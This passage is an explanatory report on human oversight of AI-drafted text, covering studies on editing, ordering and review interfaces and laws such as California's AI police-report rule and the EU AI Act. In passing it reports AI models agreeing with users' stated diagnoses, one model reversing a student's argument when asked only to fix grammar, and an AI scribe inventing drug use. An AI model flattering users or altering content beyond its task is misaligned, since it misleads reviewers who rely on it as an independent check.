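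Responsibility is partly a matter of law and trust. The Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to another May 2026 BMJ article. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop". Someone who is responsible for a decision needs to understand it and be able to stop it. Rewriting the AI's sentences doesn't help with either, so even if Whyte is right, it doesn't follow that physicians should do it.

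Some evidence supports separating the acts. In the 2026 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031 for performance relative to the better of the two working alone). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they ran many such comparisons without correcting for the number, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Imposing a procedure can also worsen performance. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which pairs who had to follow a structured protocol for working with AI were half as likely as other pairs to reach a set standard of quality within the time allowed.

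### A patient reply, a legal brief and a policy recommendation

The following allocation assumes a capable current model and a person who knows the field.

| Act | Patient reply | Legal brief | Policy recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Only to correct errors or add facts about the patient | Only where blind grading shows a gain | Mostly leave to the AI |
| Check | Urgency, warning signs and doses | Every citation and quotation | Figures, definitions and sources |
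| Choose | Whether the patient needs to be seen | Which arguments to make and which to concede | The outcome, the comparison and whose interests count |
| Veto | Discard the draft and call the patient | Refuse to file | Refuse to recommend |

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient should still check it, decide on urgency and be able to reject the draft, but should stop polishing the wording. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that evaluators often rated AI replies as highly as clinicians' own for clarity and adequacy, so there is little to gain from rewording them. Yet in live pilots, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. When drafts failed, the problem was their content. In an eye-care study covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, inappropriate replies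 generally contained a wrong recommendation or wrong or missing information.

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a similar division of work in 60 simulated consultations. An AI interviewed the patient without giving advice, then drafted a note and a message. A doctor could edit both and had to either approve the message or arrange a follow-up. The final decisions were better when the AI did the interview and drafting than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career doctors did them under the same rules. The clinicians were not used to these rules, so the comparison probably favors the AI. One of the AI's notes also failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. A doctor with two minutes to spare should use them to look for this kind of omission.

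The evidence is thinnest for the legal brief. Merali cites a 2024 study by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz that found productivity gains in legal analysis, but those gains don't show which tasks a lawyer should keep. The argument for checking citations is that the stakes are high and it is easy to confirm that a case exists. Checking that the case supports the sentence citing it is harder, because the lawyer has to read the judgment. People in the emissions experiment caught most wrong digits but few misapplied rules, so a quick look at the reference is unlikely to be enough.

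The lawyer should also choose the arguments, because the best-written brief may not serve the client. A company might prefer to lose a narrow point than to win it with an argument that a competitor could use next year. The client's priorities are local knowledge, and the AI won't account for them unless somebody tells it about them. A lawyer who wants to rewrite every paragraph for style should first find out whether other lawyers prefer the result.

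Suppose the charity officer's report must now advise the trustees whether to expand the job-training scheme or close it. Anthropic's trial suggests that she should do more than make the final recommendation herself. She should also decide what counts as success, who the trainees should be compared with and whether to include dropouts. The AI can then write the code and the prose. AI-assisted analysts in that trial had far fewer serious flaws in their work, so redoing the calculations by hand could easily make the report worse.

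Checking sources is a good task for people and AI to share. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people and AI together assessed systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than either alone. Some evidence also suggests that people still add something to policy research as a whole. In a tournament analysed in *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), economics papers by people beat papers produced entirely by AI in 82.9% of match-ups. The human papers came from published research, though, so an ordinary analyst working to a short deadline may not have the same advantage.

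Experiments can't settle whether a small rise in earnings for many trainees matters more than a large rise for the few who were furthest from work. The trustees may disagree about this, and using an average in the draft settles the question without them. The officer should ask them to choose, in plain words, before the AI runs the numbers, and they should be free to reject the recommendation even if every figure in it is right.

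## Choosing who drafts first and how suggestions are shown

The charity's trustees should choose whose interests count before the AI calculates anything. The same order, in which people write down their own view before they see the AI's, has fairly good experimental support for generating ideas but much less for medical diagnosis. The way software presents its suggestions also affects what people do with them, though most of the evidence on that comes from small studies.

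### Person first or AI first

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, for example that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some diseases. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas of their own before the software unlocked the AI.

The ideas of people who started alone overlapped less with the AI's, scoring 0.65 on a measure of shared wording, compared with 0.90 for people who had the AI from the start. They also felt more ownership of their ideas (5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). They produced more ideas on average (5.6 against 3.9), but that difference could be chance (p = 0.063), and each person's ideas were no more varied. The lower overlap comes partly from the experiment's design, because people can't copy suggestions they haven't seen. That is also a good reason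 for an organisation that wants independent ideas to have people start alone.

In medicine, the order mattered less, and any advantage came instead from seeing the AI's analysis first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered first, pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they used the AI.

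The 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap runs from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. However, this was one of three comparisons between the two orders, and Everett and colleagues call their trial exploratory. The trial gives hospitals reason to doubt that answering first is safer, but it doesn't prove that answering first is worse.

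The order also affected the AI. After the trial, the researchers examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answer first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently, but language models tend to agree with their users. A doctor who types in her diagnosis may therefore mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion. She can avoid this by writing her answer somewhere the AI can't read it.

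Which order works better may also depend on how much time people have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and asked them to write a reasoned decision about a civic problem in 10 or 30 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

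With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started alone, but with 30 minutes they wrote worse essays and remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes substantially improved the work of people who started alone but did little for those who started with the chatbot. Some people who started alone never got a chatbot, so the benefit seems to come from reading and thinking without it at first, not necessarily from consulting it later. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every group, so they would be poor judges of which order suited them.

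### Making people commit to a view

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion, usually by having them commit to a view before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI, and Sander de Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving people only partial explanations can too.

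A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 is much less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to give their own answer and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's, and could then change their answer.

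The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it got steadily worse. Its answers were correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, then 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the researchers also paired the audio of each heart sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

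Requiring physicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's made no difference to accuracy overall. As the AI got worse, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, although the answers they gave before seeing the AI's did not become significantly less accurate. In the last block, physicians who had to commit first got 52% right, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

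The difference between 52% and 65% is little more than one recording in ten. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points for the gap in the last block alone. The trial is therefore weak evidence that committing first does harm, but better evidence that it didn't protect these physicians from a failing AI, as it is meant to.

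In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct answer and agreed with every wrong one, so physicians who switched to its answer always gave up a correct one. Physicians who committed first also grew less confident in their initial answers, and this happened before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. The analysts in Anthropic's trial who switched after the agent argued against their choice may have doubted themselves in a similar way. Committing first makes a disagreement with the AI obvious, but the person still has to work out who is right.

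Only six of the 48 participants mentioned, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The group included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced doctors. They labeled isolated sounds "normal" or "abnormal" without examining a patient or having to give reasons. A doctor who has written down why she suspects a blood clot may be harder to talk out of it, but this trial didn't test that.

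### Why diagnosis and idea generation give different answers

| Task | Measure | Person first | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas for a health claim | Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Ideas for a health claim | Number of ideas | 5.6 | 3.9 (could be chance) |
| Essay in 10 minutes | Quality | Worse | Better |
| Essay in 30 minutes | Quality | Better | Worse |
| Written medical cases | Overall score | 82% | 85% (could be chance) |
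| Heart sounds with a failing AI | Accuracy in the last block | 52% | 65% |

Some of these results seem to conflict only because the researchers measured different things. Ending up close to the AI is a failure for a team that wants original ideas, but moving towards it usually helps a doctor who wants the right diagnosis, as long as the AI is good. The AI in Everett's trial scored 87% on its own. Physicians who answered before seeing its analysis also benefited from moving towards it, as their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the analysis and fell in 12.

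The heart-sound result is harder to reconcile with the others. The AI was failing, so independent judgement should have been as valuable as it is in idea generation, but committing to an answer first didn't preserve it. The essay results also conflict with those from the medical cases. Both tasks asked for a reasoned judgement, but only the essay writers who weren't rushed did better by starting alone. Time pressure may explain this, since Everett's physicians had one hour for up to six cases. But the trial didn't vary the time, and the physicians knew far more about their subject than the essay writers did.

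Research on generating ideas is also inconsistent. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which generative AI reduced fixation and improved creative performance. It contrasts this with the Midjourney experiment, where people sometimes fixated on the AI's images instead of the original example.

Having a person draft first doesn't guarantee a better result. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI* (Kahn, 2025) describes an experiment with advertisements for beauty products. Ads that experts made and an AI then edited were less effective than ads the experts made alone, and ads made entirely by AI were the most effective. The experiment didn't include ads that an AI made and experts then edited, which is the order most relevant to people finishing AI drafts.

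An AI can also go first by asking questions instead of giving an answer. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment with fourth-year medical students in China. One AI gave answers on request, and another only asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers took the tools away, 24.6% of students who had started with the questions solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start and 9% of those who had no AI. The test used a single case, and the analysis left out 107 of the 496 students. Still, the result suggests that trainees who will later review AI drafts may learn more from an AI that asks questions first.

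### One draft or several

Someone who receives only one draft can easily treat its choices as the only ones. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), novice musicians found AI useful for inspiration, but they often adopted its output without exploring many alternatives. Showing people several drafts would at least make them aware that alternatives exist.

There is also a statistical argument for several drafts. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) points out that success in developing a new product depends on the quality of the best idea, not the average one. If the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the best of three will on average beat a single draft by

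gain = 0.85 × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and ρ is the correlation between drafts. Suppose quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Three unrelated drafts give a gain of 8.5 points. If the correlation is 0.75, because they all come from the same model and share most of their choices, the gain is about 4 points. It is zero if the drafts are identical, and smaller in every case if the reviewer can't tell which draft is best.

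In Jo and Raghavan's trials, GPT-5 mini gave people very similar first drafts, so asking one model three times may add little. Reading three full reports also takes three times as long. For the charity's report, it would be better to ask for half a page listing three possible comparison groups and the result under each. The officer can then choose one before a long draft makes the choice harder to change. This recommendation rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. The officer could also still miss a fourth group that the AI left off the list.

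### Text in the line or comments beside it

The autocomplete experiments showed that inline suggestions interrupt people while they are still deciding what to say. Comments beside the text leave it unchanged until the writer acts on them.

In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) tested a system that attaches each AI comment to the passage it concerns. Twenty-two participants revised average-quality student essays, spending up to eight minutes on each. They used the attached comments for some essays and a chat window for others. The chat gave replies of about 300 words, while the comment system gave about 15 short comments per essay.

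When participants worked on grammar, word choice and style, they changed 6.8% of the text with the comments and 22.5% with the chat. They pasted in an average of 35 words of AI text at a time with the comments and 199 with the chat. One participant said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." When participants worked on argument and structure, they still pasted less at a time with the comments, but changed about as much of the text with either tool.

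With the comments, participants felt much more like the main contributor (4.0 versus 2.3 on a five-point scale) and somewhat more in control (4.1 versus 3.5), but they found the work more mentally demanding (81 versus 52 out of 100). They rated their own performance about the same with both systems. Self-ratings are much weaker evidence of essay quality than independent grades would be, so it is uncertain whether smaller edits lowered the quality of the essays.

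Smaller edits preserved a student's writing in this experiment, but they would have preserved the AI's choices if the AI had written the essay. Someone finishing an AI draft therefore needs comments not only on grammar but also on the choices in the draft, such as "This figure leaves out people who dropped out." A reviewer may also pay less attention to passages without comments, so the AI shouldn't be the only one deciding which choices to comment on.

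### Editing the draft or instructing the AI

In many tools, the reviewer can either edit the text directly or tell the AI what to change. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with writing from scratch. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third could change the draft only by giving the AI instructions. Other doctors in the study then rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

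| | From scratch | Editing directly | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time if the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The doctors rated answers from both kinds of editing as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than answers written from scratch. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the drafts a little, since 90 characters is about one sentence and a longer answer can easily look more complete. The study also has no ratings from patients, who the doctors thought would prefer shorter answers.

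Direct editing saved time mainly when doctors changed nothing. When they did make changes, it took about as long as writing from scratch. Judging by the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is enough to read its 60 or so words. So they probably read most of these drafts, but they didn't always agree with them. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but left in a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong."

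The doctors rated instructed answers as significantly less harmful on average than directly edited ones, but the number of harmful answers differed by only two (five instructed, seven directly edited). Instructions also went wrong at least five times, such as when a doctor asked the AI to remove the third sentence and it deleted the second. The software highlighted every change, which helped doctors catch these mistakes. Direct editing caused different problems, such as informal phrasing and punctuation errors in nine answers.

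One draft contained the false claim that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor edited the text directly and changed the answer to yes. Another told the AI to remove the first sentence, which removed the error but also the direct answer to the patient's question. Reviewers should probably type facts such as doses and dates themselves and use instructions when new material has to fit smoothly into the text. They should then reread the whole result, because the AI may have changed something else.

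### Making the case for each option

An obvious remedy for one-sided advice like that in Anthropic's trial is to ask the AI for the best case for each option.

Everett's system did something similar. After the physician and the AI had both analysed a case, the system could show a table of the possible diagnoses, who had proposed each one, and the evidence for and against it. Physicians did well with the system, but the table was available whether the physician or the AI went first, so we can't tell from the trial how much the table helped. In 10% of cases where the physician answered first, the AI failed to produce the table.

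The argument for two-sided advice on judgement calls therefore rests mostly on reasoning. A person who reads the case for each option at least learns that there is a choice, and she has what she needs to explain how the conclusion might change. But presenting two cases side by side can make a weak option look as good as a strong one. Two-sided advice suits choices on which competent people differ, not errors such as a wrong dose, which just need correcting. The AI can still favour one option by putting it first or arguing for it more skilfully.

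An organisation could test this by comparing flip rates between staff who get a one-sided recommendation and staff who get the best case for each option. If two-sided advice leaves more of the decision to people, the second group's flip rate should be lower.

### Warnings and explanations

Warnings about biased or exaggerated text didn't change how much people edited it. Explanations haven't reliably helped either. Bihorac describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used recovered little of that loss. In two studies included in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, adding explanations or changing how the AI fitted into clinicians' work did little to change how much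 they relied on it.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In an experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, also described by Bihorac, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, then worked through six cases. Those who had access to flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate. The gap might have been larger without the course. In an older study, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), a step meant to match physicians' trust to the AI's accuracy didn't improve their diagnoses.

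Explanations may be more useful when the reader can check them. One of the flawed suggestions in Qazi's experiment supported a wrong diagnosis with a muscle test result that a physician could have found was missing from the case notes. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes that AI agents prepare drafts linked to their sources and that software slow clinicians down at high-risk steps. The paper is an opinion piece and not a trial, but links to the patient's record give doctors a way to check a draft that a confident explanation alone does not.

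### Checks by the person who did the reporting

A reviewer can check a draft much faster if she already knows what it should say. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, gives the example of Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian newspaper that lets AI summarise its stories but not write them. The reporter who wrote the story checks the summary, and then an editor does.

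Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write a summary by hand. He thinks roughly one summary in ten needs fixing, usually because its grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. Somebody who hadn't written the story could correct the grammar but might not notice the missing point. As in cognitive forcing, the reporter forms her own view before she sees the AI's text. But she forms it by researching and writing the story, which should give her much better grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

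Kahn describes nearly the opposite arrangement at the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Junior lawyers used to spend days researching and writing memos. Now an AI writes the drafts and the junior lawyers vet them. They are still responsible for every citation, but they no longer do the initial research that might have helped them notice what a draft left out.

The newsroom figures are estimates. The editor's check adds a minute or two, so on a slow day the two checks could take as long as writing the summary. Bergens Tidende knows of no critical mistake that it has published this way, but mistakes may have gone unnoticed. Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund his research centre.

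Another way to keep the reviewer's knowledge is to have her write the text and the AI check it. Clinicians in Nairobi have tried a tool that does this with their notes (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a second AI model checks the first one's headline suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Journalists have fewer bad suggestions to read, but they still check the ones that pass.

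### A sequence for high-stakes drafts

The following order of steps suits cases where a draft could cause serious harm and the reviewer has enough time to think. The steps come from separate studies, so they may work less well together than separately.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. List the choices that matter and write down a provisional answer to each, with reasons | Trials with mixed results: it helped with ideas and unhurried essays, but not with diagnosis |
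| 2. Get the AI's answers without showing it yours | An exploratory analysis of 58 cases in one trial |
| 3. Ask for the best case for each option and how the result would change | Reasoning |
| 4. Settle disagreements by going back to the sources | Reasoning |
| 5. Let the AI write the draft from the settled choices | Partly trials: human plans made AI-written stories more varied without making them less creative |
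| 6. Revise with comments tied to passages, and type critical facts by hand | Two small studies for the editing methods, and reasoning for how to combine them |
| 7. Have someone who knows the source material check the final text | Reasoning and one newsroom's estimates |
| 8. Test the reviewers with seeded errors and monitor the AI's accuracy separately | Trials show that reviewers miss errors and failing systems; the remedy is reasoning |

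In the charity's case, the officer would first write down that she wants to count the dropouts and measure earnings after two years. She would then ask the agent to recommend a definition and a follow-up period without revealing her own choices. If the agent recommends leaving out the dropouts, she shouldn't accept that because it sounds confident, or reject it because she has already committed herself. She should ask for the result under both definitions and check which one answers the trustees' question. The agent should write the twenty pages only after she has done this.

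Her first answers are worth keeping even if they don't make her more accurate, because they show what she thought before the AI could influence her. If she changes her mind, she can add a sentence saying why.

Someone other than the user should track whether the AI is getting worse. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial didn't notice the decline, even when the AI was wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to spot such changes because they can monitor many cases at once.

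The full sequence is too slow for some work. If the officer has an hour before the trustees meet, the essay experiment suggests she should let the AI draft first. She can then spend most of the hour on the dropouts and the comparison group, and leave the wording as it is.

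## Setting what a signature and a record must prove

The charity officer can use her saved answers to see what she thought before she saw the AI's. Her trustees, a regulator or a court may want more than her word that she reviewed the report properly, especially since people often give inaccurate accounts of how an AI influenced them. What she has to show depends on which law applies, and some of the best-known rules wouldn't cover her report.

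| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Would light editing be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law on AI-drafted police reports | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if the officer reviewed the report and its facts are true |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: oversight of high-risk systems | Applies to most listed uses from 2 December 2027 | Editing isn't the test; the reviewer must be able to understand and override the system |
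| EU AI Act, Article 50(4): published text on public matters | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Not without a review of the substance, including a fact-check |
| EU GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions about people | Applies since 2018 | Not unless the person has real influence on the decision |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A: the same subject | In force since February 2026 | Probably not, if the person only changed the wording |
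| US federal Rule 11: lawyers' signatures | Long-standing | Not without a reasonable check of the law cited |

### Police reports in California

Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges use them to decide whether to hold that person before trial. Some officers now start from an AI draft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became law, describes how products such as Axon's Draft One work. The officer chooses a type of incident, and the software writes a narrative from the officer's body camera audio. The officer then fills in the gaps, edits the text and signs it. The software can't interpret the video, so officers are encouraged to say aloud what they see.

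Suppose a shop worker tells an officer that a man with a stolen jacket "pushed past me", and the AI writes, "The suspect pushed the worker." In California, using force to get away with stolen goods can turn a theft into a robbery. An officer who corrects a typo elsewhere and signs the report has endorsed a much more serious allegation than the worker made.

Under California's *Penal Code section 13663*, each police agency must have a policy requiring any report written fully or partly by AI to name the program and prominently disclose that AI was used to write it. By signing, the officer verifies that he reviewed the report and that its facts are "true and correct". Only the signed version counts as the officer's statement, but the agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

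The law sensibly sets no minimum amount of editing, since a good draft may need none. But it also doesn't require the officer to replay the recording, and his memory may not be enough to check the draft. Fortune (2024) quotes an Oklahoma City officer who called an AI draft "100% accurate" and better than anything he could have written. The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned on the recording but which the first officer didn't remember hearing. The detail may well have improved the report, but he can't confirm it from memory if a lawyer asks him about it in court. After replaying the audio, he could honestly sign a sentence that attributes the colour to his colleague.

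Some errors are easy to catch. Television station Fox 13 reported that an AI draft in a Utah trial described an officer turning into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. The committee's analysis describes a more dangerous error by a medical AI scribe. A patient with HIV mentioned pine needles in the yard, and the AI recorded the patient as an intravenous drug user. The analysis uses this case to answer an Oklahoma City detective's claim that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard", since the patient did say "needles" but the AI made up the drug use.

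### The case for and against California's law

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that prosecutors rely almost entirely on police reports and usually file cases without doing their own investigation, so everyone who uses a report should know when AI helped write it. "Due process requires transparency," the association's director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California State Senate press release.

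The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in July 2025 and found no record of which parts of a report came from the AI and which from the officer, so nobody could tell whether officers were improving the drafts or approving them without thinking. The same month, the public defenders told the committee that Draft One could already do everything the bill required if an agency changed its settings. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the final law at least makes the agency responsible for keeping the draft and the audit trail.

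The Peace Officers Research Association of California, which represents police officers, opposed the bill. It argued that the disclosure would make reports look unreliable even when AI had only corrected the grammar, that record-keeping would be expensive, and that an honest paperwork mistake could look like falsification. It also feared that the law would cover spell-checkers. That fear seems misplaced, because the definition of AI covers only systems that write narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Keeping one text file beside hours of video should also cost little.

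The objection about credibility is stronger. The same disclosure appears on a report that AI wrote entirely and on one where AI only tidied a dictated account, so a reader learns very little from the disclosure about the officer's work. Keeping the first draft partly answers this objection, since an officer who corrected the AI carefully can use the draft to show that he did.

But comparing the two versions proves less than the law's supporters suggest. After Governor Newsom signed the bill, EFF wrote that the first draft would let judges and defence lawyers readily see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer wrote. That would be true if the officer made every later change by hand, but if he asks the AI for a second version, its new sentences will also be missing from the first draft and will look like his. The bill as it stood in July 2025 would also have required a record of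 who made any changes to a report, but the final law does not. A lawyer can see that "pushed the worker" became "pushed past her", but not whether the officer or his sergeant changed it.

If the first draft and the final report are identical, the officer may have checked every line or none. Police reports are easier to check than most AI drafts because the recording still exists. An auditor can compare a sample of reports with the footage, paying particular attention to force, consent and who said what.

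Other jurisdictions have lighter requirements or have refused AI-assisted reports. Utah's law, according to EFF, requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification of accuracy. California also requires agencies to keep the first draft. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept AI-assisted narratives for now. San Diego's police asked companies about report-writing software in July 2026, according to McWhinney's *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (2026). For now, the head of the police union there opposes using it, according to McWhinney's follow-up, *Head of Cop Union Opposes AI-Police Reports* (2026).

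It is also uncertain whether the software saves time. The committee cites a 2024 trial, the only randomised one at the time, that found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write reports. If careful review uses up the time that AI drafting saves, a department that bought the software to save time has a reason to discourage it.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026). The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to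 rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

The organisation that uses the system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally keep the system's logs for at least six months. The oversight duty is close to the working definition of meaningful oversight, but Article 26 doesn't mention time or independence.

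Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 14 is therefore not yet a duty for a bank or a benefits office.

Article 14 rightly doesn't mention editing. A benefits officer who approves every recommendation unchanged can satisfy it if she understands the system and is able to override it. Rewording every letter may not be enough. Its weakness is that it describes what reviewers must be able to do but sets no standard for how often they succeed. The doctors in the heart-sound trial could override the AI, but most didn't notice it was failing. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard, since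 warnings have done little to help people who edit AI text. An employer should treat training as a start and test whether reviewers catch planted errors.

In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*. Under the draft, software that improves a finished piece of human work may fall outside the high-risk rules, for example if it makes a decision letter clearer without changing the decision. Software that recommends an outcome in a specific case doesn't count as merely preparatory, even if a person makes the final decision, because it plays "a decisive role". The Commission's examples include software that scores how likely a young suspect is to reoffend, even though officials weigh the score with other information and decide for themselves.

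This matches the evidence from Anthropic's trial better than a rule based on edits would. The guidance is less convincing about polishing, because Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument when asked only to correct the grammar. A tool that does this would fail the Commission's condition that the outcome stay the same, but its developer assesses whether it meets that condition and might never find out that it doesn't.

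The Commission's draft examples of high-risk AI in policing don't include drafting police reports. They exempt purely administrative tools from the rules but cover tools that assess the reliability of evidence. Software that turns a recording into a narrative falls somewhere between the two. A Californian officer who signs an AI draft may therefore have more specific duties than the AI Act would give a European officer, who still has duties under other laws.

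### Published text and editorial responsibility

Article 50(4) of the AI Act applies to many more writers. Since 2 August 2026, organisations have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, provided that a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

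In guidelines dated 20 July, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting spelling or grammar isn't enough, nor is a quick approval or a written policy that nobody can show they followed. Editorial control means control "exercised in practice", including the authority to reject the text, so a job title alone doesn't establish it. If AI makes substantive changes after the review, the exception no longer applies.

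An expert who checks every fact passes this test even if they change nothing, while someone who only edits lightly clearly fails it. The test is the clearest of the current rules on this point, but it is hard to enforce because the published text doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it.

If the charity were in the EU and published its job-training report on its website, it would probably have to label the report or review it properly. Checking the figures would be part of that review, but the guidelines don't specify whether a reviewer must also consider defensible alternatives to choices such as the comparison group.

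The rule doesn't cover a report that the charity sends only to its trustees, a doctor's message to a patient, or a consultant's advice to a client. The guidelines list private professional correspondence and documents on an internal network as examples of unpublished text.

An organisation can support its claim to have reviewed a text by following professional standards or by signing the EU's Code of Practice on AI-generated content. Signatories commit to having policies for human review and to making sure that somebody holds editorial responsibility (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). An organisation that wrongly claims the exception could be fined for breaking the labelling rules, by up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower.

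### Decisions about individual people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. A company might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it, and that this oversight must be more than "a token gesture". If an employee routinely applies the automated result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

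In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a German agency whose credit scores banks used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low enough score almost always led the bank to refuse the loan.

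Editing a refusal letter does nothing to satisfy Article 22, because the applicant still doesn't get the loan. Records of many cases are more useful. If bank staff never overturn a refusal, they may have no real influence, or the software may be very accurate. Measuring the flip rate on test files would help to tell which. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword Article 22 kept the word "solely", so this problem would remain.

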